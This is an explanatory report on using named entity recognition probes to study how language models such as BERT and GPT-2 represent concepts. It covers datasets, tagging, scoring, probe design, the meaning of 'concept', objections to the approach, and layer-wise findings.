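# Named entity recognition as a test of how language models represent concepts

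## What is named entity recognition, and how is it used as a probe?

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the spans of text that name something and giving each span a category, such as person, organisation or location. In the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", a correct system marks "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a location, and leaves the other words unlabelled. Engineers developed the task for information extraction, which turns text into database entries.

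Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, also use named entity recognition to test how language models represent concepts. They take a language model that wasn't trained to label names, record the vectors it computes while processing a sentence, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from those vectors. The probe's score is evidence about whether the model represents a category like "person" apart from the particular names that belong to it, and at what point in its processing it does so.

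Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, divide the task into two parts. Mention detection finds where each mention, a stretch of text that names an entity, begins and ends. Entity typing assigns a category to each mention. A system can get one part right and the other wrong. For example, it may pick out "Ekeus" correctly but wrongly label it a place, or it may recognise an organisation but cut its name one word short. Entity typing bears more directly on concepts because it deals with categories, but many published scores combine the two parts.

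### Where the task and its labels come from

The term "named entity" comes from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), as Sekine recounts in *Named Entity*. These were American evaluations of text-processing systems, run by a Navy laboratory with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team ran its system on unseen messages, and the organisers scored the output against a hand-made answer key. By the fifth round, in 1993, the evaluations had become unwieldy. One task required systems to fill in 47-slot forms about joint ventures, the instructions ran to more than 40 pages, and most teams spent six months on the work.

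Grishman and Sundheim, in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, describe a planning meeting in December 1993 where researchers and officials looked for components that would be useful on their own, would work on text about any subject, and could soon run automatically with high accuracy. Identifying the names of people, organisations and places met these criteria. The sixth round, MUC-6, introduced it as the "named entity" task in 1995, and the final version also covered dates, times, sums of money and percentages.

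Fifteen of the 16 sites in the MUC-6 evaluation entered the named entity task. The best system found 96% of the items it should have found, and 97% of its answers were correct. Sundheim's *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation* compares the system's combined score on the 30 test articles, 96.42, with the 96.68 that one human annotator reached when scored against another. The articles all came from the *Wall Street Journal*, where capital letters are a reliable guide to names. When the winning team ran its system on an all-capitals version of the same test, it found only 85% of the items, and 89% of its answers were correct.

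Probing researchers adopted two later collections of labelled text. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) presents a corpus of Reuters news stories from 1996, with a parallel set in German. Names are labelled as person, organisation, location or miscellaneous. The English training set has 203,621 words and punctuation marks, and the English test set has 46,435, containing 5,648 names. The miscellaneous category covers names that fit nowhere else, including adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as the "1000 Lakes Rally". Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder call it very diverse.

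OntoNotes uses finer categories. Its documentation, *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues, 2012), lists 11 kinds of name: person; nationality or religious or political group (NORP); facility; organisation; countries, cities and states (GPE, usually read as "geopolitical entity"); other locations, such as mountain ranges and bodies of water; product; event; work of art; law; and language. It also lists seven kinds of value, including dates, money and ordinal numbers. The English text includes news, talk shows, weblogs, telephone conversations and the New Testament.

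These categories are conventions that differ between annotation schemes. Under the MUC-6 rules, annotators left adjectives like "American" unmarked. CoNLL-2003 labels nationality adjectives as miscellaneous, and OntoNotes labels them NORP. Baghdad and the Tigris are both locations in CoNLL-2003, but OntoNotes labels the city GPE and the river location. A probe learns whichever scheme its training labels follow. Doing well on CoNLL's miscellaneous names therefore doesn't show that the model has a concept of the miscellaneous, because the probe may have picked up several unrelated properties and given them one label.

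### From spans to tags

A probe of the usual kind gives one answer per token, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Names often run over several tokens, so researchers need a way to write spans as token labels. The standard device is B/I/O tagging. B marks the first token of a mention, I marks a token inside a mention, and O marks a token outside any mention. B and I also carry the category. Here is a sentence with OntoNotes categories:

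| Token | Tag |
|---|---|
| Maria | B-PERSON |
| praised | O |
| New | B-EVENT |
| York | I-EVENT |
| Film | I-EVENT |
| Festival | I-EVENT |
| organisers | O |
| in | O |
| Boston | B-GPE |

If the sentence were only "Maria praised New York", the last two words would be tagged B-GPE and I-GPE. In the festival's name, the same two words are part of an event, and the city gets no separate tag because each token can have only one. Popovič and Färber use this phrase to show how a word's correct label can depend on its neighbours.

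The B tag separates adjacent names. Without it, the names of two people with no comma between them would merge into one. The original CoNLL-2003 files use B only in that situation and begin every other name with I, whereas Popovič and Färber put a B at the start of every mention. Researchers who compare results have to convert one format into the other. Each category has a B and an I, and all categories share a single O, so four categories make nine tags and 18 make 37. The copy of OntoNotes distributed by the company Hugging Face has 37.

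### How to score the answers

Three measures are standard, and all of them count mentions, not tokens. Precision is the share of the system's proposed mentions that are correct. Recall is the share of the mentions in the answer key that the system found. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a good F1 by labelling very cautiously or by labelling almost everything. In the CoNLL-2003 evaluation, a mention counts as correct only if its boundaries and category both match the answer key exactly.

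Suppose a classifier gets every tag in the table right except the one for "Festival", which it marks O. It has labelled eight of nine tokens correctly, or 89%. But its tags mark three mentions, "Maria", "New York Film" and "Boston", and only two match. Precision and recall are both two thirds, so F1 is 67%.

The gap between token accuracy and F1 can be much wider. In a sentence of 20 tokens where "Maria" and "Boston" are the only names, a classifier that labels every token O (not part of a name) is right about 18 of them, an accuracy of 90%. It finds neither name, so its recall is zero. It also proposes no names, so its precision is zero divided by zero, which scorers conventionally set to zero, and its F1 is zero as well. The English test set of CoNLL-2003 has 5,648 names, each at least one token long, among 46,435 tokens, so a classifier that has learned nothing could reach a token accuracy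 of up to 88% by labeling every token O. Readers therefore need to know which measure a probing result uses before they can judge it.

### Hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. BERT-base, which Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each of its hidden states has 768 components. The nine tokens in the table give 108 hidden states, and a researcher can read out and study any of them.

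The type of model determines which other tokens can contribute to a token's hidden state. BERT is an encoder, which takes in the whole text at once. Its attention runs in both directions, so the vector for "York" can carry information about "Festival". GPT-2 and the models behind today's chat assistants generate text from left to right. Their attention runs only backwards, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

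Because a left-to-right model cannot see later words, its hidden state at "York" in "Maria praised New York" is the same whether the text stops there or continues with "Film Festival organisers". No probe on that vector, however powerful, can label "York" as part of an event in one case and a place in the other. This limitation no longer applies at "Festival", where the model has processed the entire name.

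Sometimes the context that determines a name's category comes only after the name. Popovič and Färber give the example "Harry Potter is a book title", where a probe limited to the first two words will reasonably answer "person". They found that such cases did limited harm to overall scores in English, and they expect more harm in languages that more often put the deciding context after the name. Such an error reflects what the model had been given by that point and is not evidence that the model lacks the category.

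### The linear probe

The simplest probe is a single formula applied to one hidden state *h*:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

*W* is a table of numbers with one row per label and one column per component of *h*. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the components of *h*, using the weights in that label's row, plus a constant from *b*. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the scores for person, place and outside are 2, 0 and −1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the probe predicts "person". A probe that uses only this weighted sum to compute its scores is called a linear probe.

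Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this form of probe in *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot*, applying it to CoNLL-2003 with five labels (the four categories and "outside"). For a model the size of BERT-base, the probe has 5 × 768 weights and 5 constants, or 3,845 parameters, compared with roughly 110 million in the model.

To train the probe, the researcher divides sentences with known tags into a training set and a test set, usually with a third set for choosing settings. The researcher then runs the sentences through the language model, whose weights stay fixed ("frozen"), and stores the hidden state of every token at every layer. *W* and *b* start at arbitrary values. For each training token, the probe computes the probability of each tag, and an optimiser adjusts *W* and *b* slightly to make the correct tag more probable. The optimiser typically does this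 by reducing the negative logarithm of the correct tag's probability, which is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows large as it approaches zero.

Training the probe doesn't change the language model or its hidden states, so the probe's success must come from information already in those states or from what the probe learned in its own few thousand parameters. Researchers keep the probe small to make the latter less likely, and they test for it with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

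The researcher trains a separate probe for each layer and scores it on test sentences outside its training set, which gives a curve of F1 against depth. If the probe for a layer scores well, the category is decodable there, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden states, whether or not the model uses that information.

When a name spans several tokens, researchers also have to decide how to assign one category to the whole mention. A probe that labels each token independently can be inconsistent, and in a left-to-right model it may well label "New York" as a place and "Festival" as an event within a single mention. EMBER, Popovič and Färber's system for labelling names while a model generates text, gives the whole mention the category predicted at its final token, where the model has had the most context. The other common choice is to average hidden states. Zhao and colleagues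 average those of the fragments that make up a word, and a researcher can do the same across a whole mention. The choice probably matters less in an encoder, where every token has access to the full sentence. In a left-to-right model, an average over "New York Film Festival" includes the vector for "New", which the model computed without access to the words that follow.

To reduce a whole mention to one vector, a researcher must also know where the mention starts and ends. If those boundaries come from the dataset's annotations, the probe is only doing entity typing, which may be the easier part of the task. Popovič and Färber found that mention detection was the main bottleneck in their own system. Scores from this set-up are not directly comparable with scores for full NER.

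### Probing by prompting

Popovič and Färber point out that some researchers also use "probing" to mean asking the model directly in words. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the sentence, asks what kind of thing a given word names, and reads the answer from the model's output. This involves no classifier and no access to hidden states. From here on, "probe" always means the trained classifier, and the other method is called prompting.

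A linear probe and a prompt can give very different results on the same model. For their prompt, Zhao and colleagues added to each sentence the word in question, the phrase "is labelled as" and a blank, then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four category names. BERT-base reached an F1 of 96 with the linear probe and 14 with the prompt, while GPT-2 reached 48 and 8. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models hold knowledge about words that does not appear in their output.

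These numbers are weak evidence for that claim, although it may be true. The four possible answers did not include "not a name", although most words in a news story are not names. BERT-base had a recall of 100% and a precision of 7% under prompting, which is about what one would expect from a procedure that assigns a category to nearly every word. Even a model with perfect knowledge of names would do badly on that question. The score of 96 comes from labelling single words. It is higher than the 94.6 that Popovič and Färber quote for a leading system fully trained on the task, most likely because that system was scored on whole mentions.

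Another difference is that a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, while a prompt can hold only a few. Popovič and Färber's trained classifiers, which use attention weights as well as hidden states, reached an F1 of 85 on CoNLL-2003 with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Prompting with a handful of examples reached 40, in results they took from earlier work. When they cut the classifiers' training data to the same "5-shot" setting, the classifiers lost their whole advantage and also scored 40. With GPT-J, a larger model, prompting scored higher, at 50 against 35. Popovič and Färber warn that the two evaluations were not identical, so small differences mean little.

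All of these models date from 2021 or earlier, before developers routinely trained language models to follow instructions, so their prompting scores are out of date. Zhao and colleagues included one model with that training, but on a different task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Prompting accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 59%, while probe accuracy rose from 65% to 68%. Training a model to follow instructions can therefore narrow the gap between prompting and probe accuracy with little change in what a probe can decode.

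Some of the gap would remain even for a model that answers questions well, because the label sets are conventions. A prompted model has to guess from the word "miscellaneous" that the CoNLL-2003 annotators gave "Italian" that label, whereas a probe trained on the corpus has 3,438 examples of the category to learn from.

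## Why study concepts through named entities?

A probe's score on entity labels is evidence about concepts only if an entity category fits what researchers mean by "concept", and they mean several things by it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the field uses "concept" and "feature" inconsistently. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares notions of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, urges researchers to state which notion they are using.

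### What researchers mean by "concept"

In the everyday sense, a concept is a category that people use, such as "person" or "past tense". Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, make this precise by treating a concept as a hidden variable behind a text, with a fixed set of values that people can interpret. Their examples include tense, sentiment and topic. "The category of the name just mentioned" fits the definition well, with person, place and organisation as its values. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the vector *f*(*x*) from which a model predicts the next token after a text *x* is approximately

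$$f(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b$$

Here *ℓ*(*x*) lists the logarithm of the probability of each value of each concept, given the text, and *A* and *b* are constant. If this is right, the model's estimate that a name refers to a person enters the vector as part of a weighted sum, and a linear probe can often recover that sort of information. One assumption is that the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts behind it, which isn't true of a text consisting of the single word "Washington".

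In *Concept-Based Embeddings for Natural Language Processing*, Ma (2018) uses "concept" to mean an individual entity rather than a category of entities. In this usage, New York is a concept, "big apple" is one of its mentions, and location is a category of concepts. From here on, this report uses "concept" for the category and "entity" for the individual thing.

Many interpretability papers instead use "concept" for a direction in hidden-state space. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with older word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". In a linear probe for named entities, the row of weights for "person" also defines a direction, and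 the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the state's score for "person".

Saying that a model "has a direction for this concept" can mean either that a linear probe can measure the concept or that adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the model's output. An NER probe tests only whether the concept can be measured. Some concepts also don't fit on a single line. Lee and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. For categories with many members, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a result in which the category corresponds to a solid shape with its members' vectors at the corners. "City" would then be the region spanned by the vectors for Boston, Baghdad and other cities, and a probe's direction would be one way to distinguish that region from its neighbours. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts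 with Shared Geometry* (2026) mentions another proposal, demonstrated for numbers, that a concept consists of relations that stay stable across contexts.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) use "concept" differently, to mean a cluster of words that have similar hidden states and that people can recognise as a meaningful group, such as the names of ice-hockey teams.

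An entity category such as "person" is a concept in the everyday sense, while directions and clusters are possible ways for a model to store one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes a similar distinction. It defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in the hidden states that predicts the concept and also affects what the model does. By these definitions, an NER probe can find a direction that predicts "person", but further experiments are needed to show that the direction is a feature.

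*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a feature active whenever a model flatters someone may be part of the flattering behaviour rather than a concept of flattery. A system can flatter its user without activating that concept, or even having it.

### What makes the task attractive

Probes need labelled examples, and NER has had them for decades. Annotators at the University of Antwerp labelled the CoNLL-2003 news stories by hand, and the English training set contains 23,499 names, about six for every parameter in a linear probe on BERT-base. OntoNotes is four times as large, according to *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021). By contrast, a researcher who wants to probe for dishonesty has to collect examples and decide which are dishonest.

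The categories also cover thousands of different words. A probe for "month" could succeed by learning twelve words, whereas "person" has 6,600 mentions in the CoNLL-2003 training set, and no list of people's names is ever complete. The training stories date from August 1996 and the test stories from December, when new people were in the news. A probe that labels an unfamiliar name correctly must be relying on something that the hidden states of different names share, although this could be as shallow as a typical surname ending.

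Many names change category with context. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the common example of "Washington", which can be a person, a state or a city. It can also mean a government. *LLMAEL* (2024), a paper on matching names to the entities they refer to, uses a news story in which George W. Bush pledges to purge "Washington" of discord and later concedes that his opponent may win "Washington, D.C." An ambiguous name lets researchers keep the word the same while the correct label changes, so a probe that has only learned which words are usually places will get some cases wrong. The labels limit how fine a distinction researchers can test. If one label covers both a city and the government that sits there, as the name "geopolitical entity" implies for OntoNotes, a probe trained on that label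 cannot show whether the model separates the two.

Ghaddar and colleagues built a test set of 5,275 such sentences from Wikipedia. They kept a sentence if a standard NER system confidently mislabelled the name but a simple tagger that used only the neighbouring words labelled it correctly. A human checker then removed the bad examples. In one sentence Obama is a city in Japan, and in another Madrid is a politician who "won her first campaign in 1978". Both would be unfair tests of a left-to-right model if the researcher reads the hidden state at the name, because the words that determine its category come later. Agarwal and colleagues give contexts that suit these models better, such as "My name is X" and "The flight to X leaves in two hours", where the words before the gap determine the category.

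NER labels belong to specific tokens, so a researcher knows which hidden states to examine. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", they are those of the tokens in "Ekeus", which is labeled "person". The sentiment of a film review does not belong to any single token, so a researcher has to choose between, for example, the last token's hidden state and an average over all tokens, and the result may depend on the choice.

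Finally, because the labels are attached to the text and not to any model, researchers can run the same test on every new model. Zhao and colleagues, for example, applied one five-label probe to both BERT and GPT-2. Repeating the test is useful because, as Lee and colleagues point out, each new language model has a new space of hidden states, and a result for one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. *ToMMeR* (2025), a paper on detecting mentions from hidden states, cites probing studies of entities and spans from 2019 to 2025. The age of the corpora is a drawback, though, because a recent model may well have processed CoNLL-2003 sentences, labels included, before anyone probed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that developers find it increasingly hard to keep test data out of training sets gathered from the web.

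### How other probing targets compare

Researchers have probed for many properties besides entity categories. The table compares five probing targets by what determines the correct label and how well people can agree on it.

| Target | What the label depends on | How objective it is |
|---|---|---|
| A word's first letter | Spelling alone | Completely: anyone can check it |
| Part of speech | The word and its role in the sentence ("a book", "to book") | Largely, once annotators share a set of tags |
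| Entity category | The name, its context and knowledge of the world | Largely, though the boundaries between categories are conventions |
| Sentiment | The tone of a whole phrase or passage | Partly: readers differ over irony and mixed reviews |
| Truth of a statement | The meaning of the whole sentence and facts outside it | Fully for simple facts, poorly for vague or disputed claims |

First letters make a clean test, and models do represent them. Lee and colleagues mention a feature for words beginning with "w" that researchers found in Pythia-70M, a small language model. But success on this test reveals little about meaning. Truth is much closer to what safety researchers care about, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a linear probe that separated true from false statements across a range of topics. However, true statements differ from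 false ones in other ways too. People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Spain", so a probe that seems to detect truth might be detecting familiarity instead.

Entity categories are a compromise between these extremes. They involve meaning and world knowledge, yet the two annotators compared at MUC-6 agreed almost completely. However, "person" is a less interesting concept than truth, and researchers who choose it hope their findings will transfer to other concepts.

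### Four premises

To get from a good NER score to a conclusion about how language models represent concepts, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The labels pick out a concept.
2. The probe's success comes from the model's representation.
3. The model uses the information that the probe finds.
4. What holds for entity categories holds for other concepts.

Weaker conclusions need fewer of these assumptions. The claim that BERT's hidden states carry information about CoNLL-2003 labels needs only one of the four, that the probe's success comes from the model.

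The labels would fail to pick out a concept if they coincided with something simpler in the data. Agarwal and colleagues built a lookup table that gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data. On CoNLL-2003 it reached a token-level F1 of 68, compared with 91 for a system that also used context. In that corpus, then, "is a person" overlaps heavily with "is on a list of people's names", and a probe could do fairly well by detecting whether a word is on the list.

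A probe can succeed by learning the task in its own weights, even if the model doesn't represent the concept. With enough parameters and examples, it can memorise that the vectors for "Clinton" go with "person", as long as the model's vectors distinguish one word from another. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which probes for abstract concepts such as ambition, checks for such memorisation by shrinking the probe and scrambling the labels.

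The model uses the information only if something in its later processing depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that an ordinary probe shows only what can be decoded. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) sets a stricter standard. It requires units that are active when a human concept is present and whose removal destroys the concept's role in the network's predictions. For "person", removing such units might make the model worse at choosing between "she" and "it" after a name. If removing them changed nothing, that would count against the premise without refuting it, because the model may also represent the concept in other ways that the removal leaves intact.

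Findings about entity categories would not hold for other concepts if names were an easy case. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset, and that evidence about one feature doesn't justify a claim about another. Studies can also use the same label for different features. One "gender" study turned words like "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Lee and colleagues also cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. People and places are among the most common subjects in any news corpus, so they may be among the concepts that models represent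 linearly.

### Objections to the whole approach

Some researchers doubt that human categories are the right place to start. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers named in 2017 because its activity tracked the sentiment of text fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give such a unit a new word, because the familiar one makes it easy to overlook how the unit differs from human sentiment. By the same reasoning, a probe for "person" may have found a machine category that only overlaps with "person". The probe can't reveal the difference, because it can only output the labels it was given.

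The choice of categories can greatly affect what a probe finds in a model. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the game Othello that represented pieces linearly as "mine" or "yours", meaning that they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained with these labels were 99% accurate. Earlier probes trained to label pieces as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, which had suggested that the model had no linear representation of the board.

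Dalvi and colleagues make a similar complaint about predefined linguistic labels. BERT's hidden states separate soccer players from baseball players, while an NER scheme labels both "person". Fewer than a third of the clusters in BERT's last layer matched a single part of speech. A linear probe could still decode "person" correctly for all the athletes, but its score would not show whether the model represents people as one group or many.

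These objections are stronger against the claim that a model shares our concept of a person than against the claim that its states distinguish people from places. Hewitt and colleagues mostly assume rather than demonstrate that human and machine concepts differ, and their most striking examples come from programs that outplay humans. One is an unexpected move by AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and another is the chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to four grandmasters. These examples suggest that machines can have concepts that people lack, but they are weak evidence that a model trained on human writing lacks a concept as common as "person".

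*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers the hypothesis that all sufficiently large networks converge on the same concepts. If so, the mismatch should shrink with scale. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen as machines surpass people. Both predictions could be right, but for different concepts. Convergence seems more likely for categories that ordinary text marks in almost every sentence than for chess strategy.

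Another worry is that proper names work differently from most words. Anyone who knows what "dishonest" means can apply it to a new case, but the name "Ekeus" doesn't describe its bearer, so a reader has to know who he is or find a clue nearby, and often there is none. Agarwal and colleagues took the examples that a context-only system had got wrong, hid the name, and asked people to infer its category from the rest of the sentence. In most cases they couldn't. Part of what an NER probe measures is therefore probably memory for particular names, which has no obvious counterpart in a concept like dishonesty.

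English also marks names with capital letters, a cue that is much less useful in German, which capitalises all nouns. For each language, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder chose the set of CoNLL-2003 systems whose majority vote gave the best tags on the development data. Both sets had five systems, and their votes reached an F1 of 90 on the English test set and 74 on the German one. The better name lists available for English may explain some of the gap.

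Names are an important part of what language models handle, even if they are peculiar. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) calls named entities fundamental building blocks of knowledge in text, and adds that how language models represent them internally remains unclear. Even findings that applied only to names would help explain how a model stores facts about the world.

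## How much entity information do the layers of a language model hold?

A small probe can usually recover a name's category from a model's hidden states if it is given the name's boundaries. Such probes have reached F1 scores of 90 to 97 on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes, using models released between 2017 and 2023. Finding the boundaries is harder, and the results depend more on which annotation rules the probe learned. Later work also suggests that the pattern of which layers matter is more complicated than early work indicated.

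### Typing a name with known boundaries

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing. The probe receives one or two spans that annotators have already marked, and predicts a label for the span or for the relation between the two. One task is to decide whether "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing. The named entity task uses only one span. Given "Disney" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the probe should predict "organisation". Because the spans are already marked, edge probing tests entity typing but not mention detection.

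The probe's only input is the hidden states inside the span. It pools them into one vector and passes this to a small neural network, so it is somewhat more powerful than a linear probe. If the category depends on other words in the sentence, the probe can classify the span correctly only if the language model has already mixed information about those words into the span's hidden states.

A high score could still come from the name alone. To measure how much the name contributes, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on each model's word vectors before the model adds context. The table gives F1 on OntoNotes for five models from 2017 and 2018. CoVe was trained to translate English into German, ELMo is a language model with an older, recurrent design, and GPT is the predecessor of GPT-2.

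| Model | Word vectors without context | Vectors with context |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| ELMo | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| GPT | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| BERT-base | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 96.5 |

Word vectors alone, without context, achieve most of each score. The dates, sums of money and ordinal numbers in OntoNotes probably raise this baseline, because their wording often gives the category away. Context still helps with the remaining names, and in BERT-large it removes more than half of the errors made with word vectors alone. GPT gains less from context than BERT-base, perhaps because it is the only left-to-right model of the five, although its training text also differed.

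Some of the gain from context does not require a model that has learned how to combine words. When Tenney and colleagues gave the word-vector probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it recovered between 20% and 50% of the gain, depending on the model. They also replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. Averaged over all their tasks, the trained weights accounted for just over 70% of the improvement, and the random network produced the rest. Even a random network mixes information about neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use it.

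For full NER, BERT's developers recommend the version that keeps capital letters, but Tenney and colleagues found that keeping them made no difference to entity typing. Capitals may mostly help models find names and do little to help classify them.

In the same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues used a probe that takes the vector of one token and predicts that token's entity type, according to Iyyer's lecture slides *Probing / interpretability* (2024). Because this probe isn't given marked spans, its scores aren't comparable with those from edge probing.

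### Why an average layer is not a location

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used edge probing to ask which of BERT's layers hold which kind of information. They gave the probe a mixture of all the layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token *i* at layer *ℓ*, and layer 0 holds the word vectors without context. The mixing weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to one, and γ scales the result. The optimiser sets the weights and γ while it trains the probe, with separate values for each task. If layer 10 is useful for entity categories, $s_{10}$ should end up large. The "centre of gravity" summarises the weights as an average layer:

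$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

Their other measure uses test scores. They trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the top. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the gain in F1 from adding layer *ℓ*, then

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

On the 24-layer BERT-large, adding layer 1 was enough for a probe to label many of the entity examples correctly, and the rest of the improvement came in small amounts from later layers. The mixing weights leaned only slightly towards the upper layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the late gains may come from fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or a geopolitical entity. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in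 layers 9 to 20. Their explanation for this difference is that a probe can guess many easy cases from superficial statistics in the early layers.

From the average layers, they concluded that BERT reproduces the steps of a traditional language-processing system in order: parts of speech, grammar, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Iyyer still presented this order to students in slides from 2024.

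Individual sentences often departed from this pattern. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes at BERT-base's early layers labelled "toronto" a geopolitical entity. Probes at later layers correctly labelled it an organisation, since the sentence is about a sports team. The label changed after the probes for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues interpret this as the model revising its first guess. The evidence for that is a little weaker, because each layer had a separately trained probe, but it does show that information about the right answer became easier to decode with depth.

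The expected layer is an average, so F1 may not improve at the layers closest to it. Suppose F1 rises by 3 points when layer 1 is added, by 1 point with layer 2 and by 2 points with layer 12, and no other layer changes it. The expected layer is (1 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 12 × 2) / 6, or 4.8, although adding layer 4 or layer 5 didn't change F1.

The averages also depend on which examples are in the test set. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original findings on BERT-base and then grouped the examples by length. For NER, this meant the length of the name. For dependency labelling, which identifies grammatical links such as the one between a verb and its subject, it meant the distance between the two linked words. Within every length range, dependency labelling had a lower expected layer than NER. But it had a higher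 one when all the names were three to five tokens long and all the grammatical links covered nine or more, because longer examples need more layers.

Slobodkin and colleagues could put the seven tasks into 196 different orders by varying the mix of lengths. So the claim that BERT recognises entities after it has worked out the grammar depends partly on the corpus. The observation that easy names need one layer and hard ones need more is more reliable, because it doesn't rest on comparing averages between tasks.

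### EMBER: separate probes for boundaries and categories

EMBER, Popovič and Färber's system, applies probing to left-to-right models and adds mention detection. Its span probe uses attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every pair of tokens, each head assigns a weight that determines how much information the later token takes from the earlier one. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each of 48 layers, or 1,200 in all.

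EMBER labels a text in three steps:

1. The typing probe takes each token's hidden state at one chosen layer and predicts a B/I/O tag with a category. It is a neural network with one hidden layer, of 4,096 units in the best version, so it is not a linear probe.
2. The span probe takes the 1,200 attention weights between two tokens and predicts whether a mention starts at the earlier token and ends just before the later one.
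3. The system works backwards through the text. Wherever the typing probe has given a token a category and the span probe has found a mention ending there, every token in the mention gets that category.

The span probe uses the weights at the token after the name because that token shows whether the name has ended. With GPT-2 XL on CoNLL-2003, this gave an F1 of 94, compared with 91 when using the weights at the name's last token.

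The typing probe's tags alone gave GPT-2 XL an F1 of 71.09 on the CoNLL-2003 validation data. Combining the two probes, which Popovič and Färber call span propagation, raised it to 90.47. On OntoNotes, the score rose from 64.41 to 79.36. The typing probe scored low on its own because its tags within a long name often disagree, not because the hidden states lack the categories. When Popovič and Färber supplied the correct name boundaries and used only the prediction at each name's last token, GPT-2 XL reached 95.46 on CoNLL-2003 and 92.73 on OntoNotes.

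On the OntoNotes test data, the full system scored 79.26, almost the same as on the validation data. A leading system trained in full scored 91.9. On the CoNLL-2003 test data, the full system scored 85, five points lower than on the validation data, probably because the test stories are months newer than the training stories.

EMBER tied with prompting on GPT-2 XL at five examples per category. In that test, it gave each new hidden state the label of its nearest neighbour among the examples, without using trained probes. With one example per category, prompting scored 34 and EMBER 23. With 100, EMBER scored 58, but Popovič and Färber did not test prompting with that many.

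### What makes a model easier to probe

Popovič and Färber compared seven models with between 125 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Entity typing improved with the size of the hidden state, but the best and worst models were only 2.4 points apart on CoNLL-2003 and 1.4 on OntoNotes. Mention detection improved with the total number of attention heads, and the gaps were larger, at 4.6 and 7.4 points.

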